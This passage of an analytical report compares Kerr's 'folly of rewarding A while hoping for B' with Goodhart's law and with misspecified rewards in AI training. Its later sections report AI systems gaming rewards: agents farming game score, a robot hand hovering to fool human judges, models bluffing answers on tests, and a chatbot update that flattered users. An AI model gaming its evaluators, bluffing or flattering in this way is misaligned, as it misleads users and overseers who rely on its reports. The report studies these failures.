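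Rewarding A causes a further problem if people who do B lose by it. Suppose half of a company's junior managers care about B and half don't, and the company promotes 15 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second because only A counts toward promotion. One in three of those promoted will care about B. After a second round at the same rates, it will be one in five. The company would be relying on its managers to care about B while its promotions made such managers rarer in the senior ranks. Chaigneau's firm avoids this if it chooses managers directly for what they care about, but a firm that promotes from within on measured results may not.

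### Why more goals can mean less progress

If rewarding only A is risky, an organization might try to pursue everything it cares about at once, as many companies do. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote the management scholar Marshall Meyer, who found that firms commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures, and the economist Michael Jensen, who argued that managers with several goals have no way to make a reasoned decision. Ethiraj and Levinthal used a computer simulation to examine what happens to an organization with many goals.

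Their simulated firm has between one and eight goals and makes 24 decisions, each with two options. Every decision affects every goal. The computer draws the size of each effect at random between 0 and 1, separately for each goal, so an option's effect on one goal is only weakly correlated with its effects on the others. The firm's score on a goal is the average of the 24 effects. Its overall performance is the average of its scores across goals, which starts at about 0.5.

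In each period, the firm tries switching one decision to the other option and keeps the change only if no goal gets worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each experiment for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times. Performance rose to about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two, but did not improve with eight.

A short calculation explains these results. A switch has a one in two chance of improving any one goal, so the chance that it improves every goal is one in four with two goals and 1 in 256 with eight. A firm with eight goals and 24 decisions would therefore usually find no change it could accept. When a switch succeeds, it raises the decision's effect on each goal by 1/3 on average. Expected performance is then 0.5 + (1/3) × (1/2)ᴳ, where G is the number of goals. This gives 0.67, 0.58 and 0.50 for one, two and eight goals, which matches the simulation.

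Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of giving managers fewer goals to think about. In the first, the whole firm pursued only one goal. In the second, each of its four departments had its own goal or pair of goals. In the third, the firm pursued one goal at a time and switched to another after a fixed number of periods. In these experiments, the effect of one decision could depend on others, mostly those within the same department.

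All three did better than pursuing every goal at once, even though the firm's performance still counted all the goals. They worked about equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing the goals between departments worked best because somebody was looking after each one. When the firm changed goals over time, its performance fell sharply each time it turned to a new goal and undid some of its progress on the old one. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that a firm shouldn't change goals too quickly.

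They give a real example of the third approach. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, focused on quality in the early 1960s, then on cutting costs, and in the 1970s on expanding abroad. It returned to cutting costs late in that decade and began widening its product range in the early 1980s. A critic visiting in 1968 could have accused it of hoping for quality while rewarding cost-cutting. The example resembles Boettger and Greer's second condition and shows how a short-term inconsistency can be part of a plan. However, one successful company isn't enough evidence that the plan caused the success.

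The advantage of pursuing a single goal depends on how it relates to the others. Pursuing one goal was the best of the three approaches when the goals happened to be positively correlated, because progress on one helped the others. When they were negatively correlated, pursuing one hurt the rest, and changing goals over time worked better. This agrees with the multitask model, in which the case for rewarding one task is strongest when it helps the other.

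Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of decisions, departments and connections, and let the firm occasionally change a quarter of its decisions at once. The main results held, so they don't depend on the particular numbers, but these checks can't show that real managers behave like simulated ones.

The crucial assumption is that managers can't trade one goal off against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial if managers can add up the effects of a decision. The next table shows how much this matters by comparing expected performance under three rules for accepting a change, in the simpler version of the firm where decisions don't interact. The first column follows their rule, and the other two come from the same kind of calculation as the one above.

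| Number of goals | No goal may get worse | Only one goal counts | The average of all goals must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

A manager with eight goals does only slightly better by pursuing one of them than by insisting on progress in all eight. A manager who could weigh the goals against each other, even by averaging them, would gain nearly three times as much as one who pursued a single goal.

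Ethiraj and Levinthal defend their assumption with research showing that people are bad at combining different kinds of gains and losses. People keep separate mental budgets for food and entertainment, for instance, and simple formulas often outperform expert judgment. This supports the view that managers weigh goals badly, but not that they reject every change with a disadvantage. Managers raise prices knowing that some customers will leave. The success of simple formulas could also be a reason to give managers a formula for combining goals, although Ridgway's example of the Air Force's composite score suggests that this can cause problems too.

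The simulation also leaves out much of what worried Kerr. Nobody in it is paid or has interests of their own, every goal is measured without error, and nobody cheats. It models how people search for improvements when they have many instructions, and it applies to rewards only if people treat a reward as an instruction. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the agent can weigh her tasks perfectly well, but the principal can't see one of them.

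The rule that no goal may get worse is more realistic for a committee than for a single manager. If eight departments must agree before a hospital can change its admissions procedure, and each looks only at its own target, then each has a veto. The hospital could end up unable to change anything, even if all eight targets are sensible. It might do better to let one person accept a small loss on one target for a large gain on another.

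## Is the folly one of the four kinds of Goodhart effect?

Kerr's article and Goodhart's law both concern people who aim at one thing and get another. Later writers have sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds. If the two were the same idea, a manager with a bad reward system could use this classification to choose a remedy.

### What Goodhart claimed

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?*, he found a fairly stable relationship, which the Bank used as one argument for lifting its limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes deposits that earn interest.

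Goodhart blames much of this on the change of policy. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, so they offered much higher interest. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing their loans straight back into a bank. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Narrow money, which the Bank relied on less, followed its old pattern.

Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the measure that broke down most was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to follow. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why that measure did worse than the rest. Central banks tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record, so it was likely to become less steady, just as last year's top salesperson will probably sell less this year. But this should only have brought it back toward the others.

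At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. Most people know the law from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

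Both versions of Goodhart's law describe a change, in which an existing regularity collapses or a good measure stops being good. Kerr's definition of a fouled-up reward system doesn't require a change, so a reward system can meet it on its first day.

### The four kinds

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal (G) and its proxy (M) to collapse. It calls the person pursuing the goal the regulator. A basketball coach who wants good players (G) and looks for tall ones (M) can illustrate all four kinds.

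In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

Choosing the people with the highest M selects for noise as well as G. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from Garrabrant's institute, MIRI, gives the example of basketball, where the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. If ability and noise vary equally, candidates who score 30 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be only 15 points above the mean in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of Goodhart effect unavoidable because every inexact proxy contains some error.

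The *extremal* kind occurs when the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. In the simplest model, the relationship changes at some threshold *a*:

G = M + x when M is at most *a*, and G = M + y when M is above *a*

Being six and a half feet tall helps a basketball player. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who extrapolated from the records of ordinary players would have wrongly expected him to be unbeatable.

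In the *causal* kind, the regulator acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. In the simplest model, the regulator sets M directly and G doesn't change. If a coach gives players platform shoes, the team gets taller but plays no better. This can happen even if the regulator misunderstands nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that building enough windmills in an area can slow the wind there.

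In the *adversarial* kind, someone else with different goals causes the collapse. This can happen without any incentive from the regulator. Suppose a scout wants his friends' sons on the team and knows the coach will choose by height. He puts forward the tallest of them, whatever their ability, and the coach picks them for their height. In the model, the coach's proxy is G + X, where X is height that adds nothing to ability, and the scout selects for his own goal multiplied by X.

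The other adversarial cases are *cobra effects*, in which the regulator does offer an incentive. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The incentive adds the proxy to what the agent already wanted:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

The agent then looks for a way to raise M that the regulator hadn't considered. Basketball players who want a contract have long exaggerated their heights, and in 2019 the National Basketball Association began making teams certify players' heights.

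The four kinds don't fit the definition equally well. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the regressional kind isn't a Goodhart effect at all, because the proxy is no worse a guide at high scores than at lower ones. In the example above, each extra point on the proxy corresponds to half a point more ability on average, however high the score. The correlation drops from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.30 among the top 1 percent, but only because the top candidates have such similar scores.

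### Sorting the cases

Only the adversarial kind could describe the folly, because Kerr's explanation is that people find out what brings rewards and do it. If a coach secretly picks basketball players by height, nobody will exaggerate their height, but he may still pick a clumsy seven-footer. In Kerr's cases, by contrast, secrecy would mostly remove the problem. Regressional effects can occur alongside a folly, but they don't depend on people responding to rewards. A team that signs last season's top scorers will get some who had a lucky year, even if no player changed how he played.

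Even an adversarial Goodhart effect requires a relationship between A and B that then collapses. The table sorts the cases by how A was related to B before anyone responded to the reward. The classification is this report's own, not Kerr's or Manheim and Garrabrant's.

| How A was related to B at the start | Cases | Goodhart kind |
|---|---|---|
| A was a fair sign of B | Grades; job placements lasting 60 days; complaints about insurance claims | Adversarial (cobra effect) |
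| A was one of several things the rewarder wanted | Professors' research; scoring in basketball | None, as far as the neglected work is concerned |
| A was not a sign of B | The soldier's tour of duty; the insurance firm's absence rule; budgets based on last year's spending; the number of children in an orphanage | None |
| The rewarder may have wanted A | Flattery at the manufacturer; low penalties for pollution; training that nobody evaluates | None, if the rewarder did want A |

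The job counselors are an example of a collapse. Suppose that before the agency rewarded 60-day placements, 60 of every 100 clients kept a job that long, and 48 of those 60 still had it after a year. The measure was good because 80 percent of the apparent successes were real. With the reward, counselors coax badly matched clients into staying for the two months. Now 90 of every 100 last 60 days, but only 45 last a year. The measure has risen by half, but fewer people have lasting jobs, and only 50 percent of the apparent successes are real.

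Counselors could also raise the figure by choosing clients who would have found work anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a non-causal cobra effect, because the counselors raise the figure by selecting cases rather than by changing what produces it.

Complaints about insurance claims belong in the same row, although they look like a bad measure from the start because they mostly revealed underpayments. As long as clerks made mistakes in both directions, a clerk who made twice as many mistakes would have drawn about twice as many complaints, so the count could be used to rank clerks fairly well. This stopped working when clerks learned to pay the larger sum whenever they were in doubt.

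When a teacher changes grades, Manheim and Garrabrant classify it as a causal Goodhart effect if the teacher is the regulator, and as another kind if the teacher is an agent. Kerr's cheating students are agents, and so is a teacher who raises a grade to avoid a lawsuit.

Research belongs in the second row because Hattie and Marsh found practically no correlation between research and teaching, which leaves almost no correlation to collapse. However, they combined studies from a period when universities already rewarded research, so we can't rule out that the correlation was once higher.

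The same reward can also cause a Goodhart effect in relation to another goal. A publication count is little evidence of good teaching, but it was probably once a fair sign of good research. If professors respond by publishing several versions of the same paper, the count becomes a worse sign of good research, which is a cobra effect. Similarly, shareholders want quarterly earnings for their own sake, but earnings are also evidence of how well a company is doing. They become less reliable evidence if managers cut research to raise them.

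The budget case also depends on whether we take the government's goal to be thrift or giving each department what it needs. Last year's spending was never a sign of thrift, but it was a reasonable sign of need until departments began using up their money at the end of the year.

The insurance firm's absence rule failed to reward performance from the start, because attendance was a poor guide to whether a clerk paid claims correctly. There was no relationship between the two for the rule to weaken. But the count of absences would have been a fair measure of attendance until clerks learned to stretch one absence to avoid another.

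By definition, a Goodhart effect involves a goal that the regulator really has, so the cases in the last row are excluded if the rewarder was content with A. A manager who enjoys flattery and rewards it, for example, has no other goal that the flattery could fail to serve. But a rewarder who sincerely hoped for B at first might end up protecting the figures for A. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

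### The case for a single category

The cobra effect has the same structure as Kerr's folly. In both, a principal adds an incentive to the goals an agent already has. The department head who refuses to economize fits this structure, because she weighs the threat to her budget along with the other things she cares about. Every cobra effect is also a folly, at least on the weak reading. The authorities in the story paid for dead cobras (A) and hoped for fewer live ones (B).

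There are also reasons not to be strict about the word "collapse". Manheim and Garrabrant include the regressional kind, in which arguably nothing collapses. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial kind is too broad and leaves out useful distinctions between badly designed incentives. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had acknowledged that this kind was less clear than the others and needed more work. A revised scheme might cover all of Kerr's cases.

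One distinction the critique proposes would fit Kerr's insurance firm. A reward can be highest for the best outcome and still encourage people to move away from it. The critique's example is a tax of 10 percent on incomes up to a threshold and 15 percent on the whole of any income above it. If the threshold is $50,000, someone who earns one dollar more ends up about $2,500 worse off. Under the firm's absence rule, perfect attendance was the safest course, but a clerk already off sick for the second time could do better by staying at home.

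In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth treats the folly and Goodhart's law as the same phenomenon. He states the law in its popular form and cites both Goodhart and Kerr as its sources. His account of proxies can supply an argument that the two are the same, which the shared citation alone does not.

Neth studies a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which many features of the world matter but the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and any used on a feature outside the proxy could raise the proxy instead. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. This happens even if the proxy was never correlated with those features.

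His example has two features, happiness and beauty, but research (x) and teaching (y) would do just as well. Their total value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of research or teaching takes twice the resources of the last. The best combination is about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a university starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and rewards only research. Research can rise to 3.58 before teaching has to fall, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, each gain in research reduces teaching by a larger amount. The university ends up with 4.25 units of research and no teaching, down from its starting total of 6.

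If the university starts with only 2 of each, the same reward takes it from 4 to 4.25, a slight improvement. Neth therefore proposes that maximizing a proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing when some neglected feature matters so much at present that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing all of it. This result covers only the long run, not how quickly the harm arrives.

This account usefully groups grades with research, because in both cases people neglect something the reward leaves out. It also explains why pressure can help in small amounts but hurt in large ones.

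### Where a single category fails

The budget case does not fit the literal definition of a Goodhart effect. The more a department spends, the less it saves. That was true before governments based budgets on spending and it is still true afterward, so the relationship has not collapsed. The reward fails because spending and thrift are negatively related, and it would fail even if no department found a way around the rules.

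The tour of duty example has no proxy. The army chose the one-year tour for reasons such as fairness, not because it had noticed that time served correlated with obedience. If we called time served a proxy with a correlation of zero, any reward would count as a proxy for whatever the rewarder wants.

Neth's broader account has the same difficulty with these two cases, because he describes a proxy as something related to the value we care about. Test scores are related to education in that sense, but spending isn't a simplified version of thrift.

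Manheim and Garrabrant treat perverse incentives as separate from the failures they classify, though closely related. The folly and the Goodhart effect overlap in the cobra effect, but each includes cases that the other does not. The clumsy seven-footer is a Goodhart effect on their scheme but not a folly, because nobody did anything to earn a reward. The tour of duty is only a folly. A reward that encourages the wrong behavior from the start is closer to what AI researchers call a misspecified reward.

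Anyone who still prefers a single category will have to subdivide it. Neth distinguishes proxies that work at first, which he calls "locally valid", from proxies that make things worse immediately. Most of the proxies in the first row of the table are locally valid, but the one in the budget case makes things worse immediately.

### What depends on the choice

The two failures can be detected at different times. An agency that checked its files before rewarding 60-day placements would have found that most clients who lasted 60 days also lasted a year, a good reason to go ahead. Goodhart's estimates also looked sound until the Bank relied on them. A short trial could be just as misleading, because counselors need time to learn how to raise the figure. By contrast, the army could have found the flaw in the tour of duty before sending anyone to Vietnam, by asking whether a month served shows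 that a soldier has followed orders.

They also need different remedies. If a good measure fails under pressure, an organization can keep it and reduce the pressure, for example by making the reward smaller or checking a random sample of cases. Kerr thought in 1975 that the insurance firm's tiny merit raises had limited overpayment in this way. If a department's budget rewards spending when the government wants thrift, a smaller reward does less damage, but under Baker's formula the right incentive would penalize spending.

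Neth considers two further remedies. The first is to change the proxy whenever it stops working. He objects that this requires us to measure the features the old proxy left out, and if we could do that, we might not have needed a proxy. The second is to pursue a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires us to know only whether things are getting better or worse, which is much less. But both remedies are meant to use the period in which a proxy works, and a reward that never encouraged B has no such period.

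The army would have needed a different reward, such as a tour measured in missions. Missions flown would then have been a proxy, because a crew can fly a mission without carrying it out, as the British crews who released their bombs early may have done. An organization that corrects a folly by finding a measure of B should therefore expect people to start pursuing the measure instead of B.

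## Is it the same as a misspecified reward in AI training?

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system tries something, a program or a person gives it a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they use a simpler reward. That reward is *misspecified* if it ranks outcomes differently than the designer would, even if the difference has not yet affected the system's behavior.

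Misspecification describes Kerr's budget case, but the Goodhart effect does not. A budget based on last year's spending ranks a department that spends $10 million above one that does the same work for $9 million. A government that wants thrift would prefer the second department, so the ranking is wrong from the start.

The tour of duty counts as a misspecified reward if the term covers rewarding two behaviors equally when the designer prefers one. A soldier who obeyed dangerous orders and one who avoided them both went home after a year, though the army preferred the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as any failure of the reward to preserve the designer's order of preference, which includes ties like this one.

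Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter test. They call a reward *hackable* if one way of behaving can earn more reward than another that the designer prefers. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values those two rooms at 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no choice of rooms earns more reward than another that the owner values more.

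Even this second reward fails if the robot can vary what it does from day to day. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. It averages 0.9 on the reward and 1.9 on what the owner wants. Another robot cleans only the attic, every day, and scores 1 on both. The reward ranks the second robot higher, though the owner would prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can mix its behavior freely, a reward can avoid such reversals only if it ranks everything as the designer does or if one of the two rankings treats everything as equal.

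Nearly every practical reward is hackable in principle. If we know that a reward is misspecified, we know that it could go wrong, but not how badly or how soon. The weak reading of Kerr's folly has the same drawback, since it covers nearly every organization.

### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

An AI system can also go wrong when its reward is well specified. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes *outer alignment*, which means providing a well-specified reward, from *inner alignment*, which means making sure the system learns desirable goals from its training.

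Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced a clear inner failure in a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been for the coin, but in training, going right had earned the same score as getting the coin.

Kerr's folly is an outer failure. The department head in his example understands what the budget system rewards and responds sensibly to it. Merton's officials, who came to value rules for their own sake, more closely resemble the agent that ran past the coin, because they had learned a goal that nobody meant to teach them.

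### Which of Kerr's causes it matches

At least two works on AI and law cite Kerr on reward misspecification. A footnote in *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes his article as a classic on "reward misspecification for human agents" and adds that the same issue applies to AI. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) also cites him in a footnote. Neither footnote goes through his four causes, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

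The first cause, fascination with an "objective" criterion, has a good match in the computer game NetHack. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. An untrained agent would almost never earn a reward for doing this, so researchers often train agents on the game's score, which goes up when they kill monsters, collect gold or descend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand anecdotes, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. The score was precise and easy to compute, like General Electric's count of turbines that had left company property.

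The second cause was an overemphasis on visible behavior. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which showed the hand closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. The judges wanted a grasp but could reward only what they saw from one angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

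Kerr's cases also fit a more detailed classification. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways to get a reward wrong and illustrates them with a traffic-control system.

| Fault in the reward | Traffic example | Similar case from Kerr |
|---|---|---|
| It counts the right things but gives them the wrong weights | Short commutes count for too much compared with low emissions | Universities that reward research far more than teaching |
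| It uses the wrong quantity to represent a goal | Average speed stands in for commuting time | Turbines that counted as delivered once they left company property |
| It covers only part of what matters | The system monitors highways but not local streets | A count of complaints that caught underpaid claims but not overpaid ones |

The paper tested nine such rewards, and training on five of them led to less of what the designers wanted. In one, a system controlled a car joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small models let the car merge, but larger models stopped it on the ramp because the cars already on the highway then didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

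The reward had the same flaw for both sizes of model, but only the larger models exploited it. A designer who had tested only small models would have seen no problem. This is a good reason to define misspecification by the reward itself rather than by the behavior it has produced so far. Similarly, the measure of accuracy in Kerr's insurance firm was faulty before any clerk realized that overpaying claims was to their advantage.

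### Contracts that leave things out

Economists have spent decades studying a human version of this problem, the incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives parallel reasons why contracts are incomplete and rewards are misspecified. The last column of the table adds the nearest match in the debate about Kerr.

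| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | Designers overlook side effects | Ignorance, which Kerr did not list |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money | An "objective" criterion, which is cheap to apply |
| A court couldn't verify what happened | Nobody knows how to build the goal into a reward | Visible behavior |
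| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Boettger and Greer's organization in transition |
| A court will fill the gaps | Someone else will fill the gaps | A supervisor who corrects a poor measure |
| One party gains by leaving something out | Designers withhold information to improve learning, or a system protects its current reward | Hypocrisy, but only loosely |

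The last match is loose because a designer who withholds information from a system in training is usually trying to get what she says she wants, whereas Kerr's hypocrites are not. Equity doesn't appear in the table.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, "folly" is often too harsh a word. It fits the insurance firm, which could easily have improved its measure, but not a university, which has no easy way to improve its measure of lasting learning.

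They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice for such cases to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can't easily reward it for letting other drivers in. If both matter, it may be best to weaken the reward for speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

The most useful example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" shows how people and machines differ. Someone trains a robot to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover will walk around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention it, because custom and law add unwritten terms to the contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel guilty.

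Kerr defines a reward system broadly enough to include guilt, embarrassment and lawsuits. For a person, then, the bonus scheme is only a small part of the reward system, and the other parts often correct its mistakes. This may be why so few professors give up teaching altogether. A robot trained on a simple reward has no other incentives, so one that maximized a reward for research alone would stop teaching.

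### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the result behind Neth's university example, that a system which settles at its highest possible reward has driven every omitted feature to its minimum. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the reward counts only the first two. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The numbers in the table are made up, but they obey this limit and assume that no quantity can go below zero.

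| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the reward raises the site's value from 16 to 20 before lowering it, and the value doesn't fall back to 16 until the reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum. Gaining the last 1 percent of reward then lowers the value by about 12 percent. An organization whose people pursue a target halfheartedly may never reach this stage, but a computer that searches for the maximum can.

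Whether the site ends up worse off depends on where it started. The same is true in Neth's university example, where rewarding only research leaves the university worse off if it started with 3 units each of research and teaching, but slightly better off if it started with 2 of each.

This matters for a second, more dramatic theorem, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that pursuing an incomplete reward can make the world arbitrarily bad under a condition they call compactness. Compactness means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Neth's first objection is that the theorem also requires that some omitted feature can fall low enough, and often it can't. Teaching can't go below zero, which is why the university that started with 2 units each of research and teaching ended up better off. Neth's second objection is that compactness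 rules out any scale of value with a worst possible score. If we squeeze the university's total onto a scale from 0 to 1, compactness fails, but the best mix of research and teaching stays the same, and rewarding research alone still misses it.

Neth replaces compactness with a simpler condition. If the best achievable outcome includes more than the minimum of some feature the reward omits, maximizing the reward can't reach that outcome. The condition seems to hold in nearly all of Kerr's cases, since hardly anyone thinks the ideal university does no teaching. But the result shows only that a better outcome was possible, not that the reward made things worse than they were.

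Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine what happens if people can change the reward while the system is running. If the system might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. If it never wastes anything, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can keep improving matters by always rewarding the features that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. A company that reviews its bonuses once a year relies on its staff being slow to exploit them, but an AI system may exploit its reward too quickly for a yearly review to help.

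### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often state false things with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this happens partly because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than answering "I don't know".

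A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points,

expected score from guessing = *p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of one point makes it worthwhile to guess only when the model is more than 50 percent sure, and a penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75 percent.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four researchers worked, compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show each model's score per 100 questions under the two scoring rules, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

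| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |

Under the usual rule, the model that was wrong three times as often looks slightly better.

This is one of the few AI cases that meet Kerr's strict definition. The people who set the tests want to discourage bluffing and would prefer models to admit when they don't know, but the scoring rewards bluffing and gives no credit for the admission. It is also partly an ordinary human folly, because test scores influence developers as well as models. Developers compete for places on public leaderboards, so the scoring rule gives them a reason to release models that guess.

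Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main existing tests instead of adding new tests for false statements. This is Kerr's preferred remedy of changing the reward. Their reasoning is sound, because if ten popular tests reward guessing and one new test penalizes it, a developer still gains by building a model that guesses.

Some evidence suggests that changing the reward changes what models do. In *TruthRL*, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that ranked admitting ignorance above a wrong answer but below a right one. These models gave 28.9 percent fewer false answers than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the researchers judged success by much the same standard they had used for the reward, so the result doesn't rule out new problems, such as models declining too many questions they could have answered.

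Changing the public tests is harder because many people have to agree. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a test that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and only three of the models it first examined scored above zero. That result confirms that models were guessing too much, but it can't show that the new scoring helps, since developers had built those models under the old rules.

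### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. That May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thought that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

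The closest of Kerr's cases is the "yes man" at the manufacturer. The fault seems to have been in the weights, as in the first row of the traffic table, because user ratings contain useful information but OpenAI had given them too much influence. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, recommends scoring models against a checklist of several criteria instead of a single number to reduce the risk of misspecification. That may help, but the GPT-4o update went wrong after OpenAI added a criterion. Someone still has to decide how much each item counts, which was Ridgway's complaint about composite scores in 1956.

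It is hard to say whether this was only a mistake. The new model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A critic could call this hypocrisy, since a company that makes money from a chatbot gains when people enjoy using it. But the testers were vague and did not identify the reward as the cause, so an honest manager might well have overruled them. The quick withdrawal doesn't show that it was only a mistake either, because it came after users had complained in public.

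### Where the comparison breaks down

A misspecified reward is a mistake by definition, so the term doesn't cover hypocrisy or equity, the two of Kerr's causes in which the rewarders get what they want.

Whether a reward is an error also depends on whose wishes count. Suppose a company says it wants its users to spend their time well, but trains its recommendation system to keep them watching because that sells advertisements. The reward is correct if judged by what the company wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would call it misspecified, because their broader standard includes the values of users and anyone else the system affects. Calling it a design problem would still be misleading, because better engineering won't help if the company already has the reward it wants.

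People and AI systems also respond to rewards for different reasons. Employees arrive with their own goals and can weigh a reward against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system, at least in principle, gets its goal from its designer, so the two start with the same goal. A conflict arises only when the written reward differs from what the designer meant.

In training, the reward changes the system itself. Kerr considered training people to share an organization's goals and thought it unlikely to work. In AI, such training is the normal method, and the reward is one of its tools. This makes Skinner's account of behavior a better guide than Vroom's. The NetHack agents killed some monsters by trial and error, the score went up, and training made them do it more. They didn't read the scoring rules and calculate that monsters were worth more than the amulet.

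A misspecified reward can therefore do harm even after developers stop using it. Employees have no more reason to chase a bad bonus once their company cancels it, but a model keeps the habits it has learned after developers stop rewarding it, which they usually do before release. However, developers can retrain or replace a model within days, as OpenAI did, without persuading anyone. More capable models may come to resemble Kerr's employees more closely. Wang and colleagues argue that models can learn to distinguish whoever or whatever scores them from the task, and to work on satisfying the scorer.

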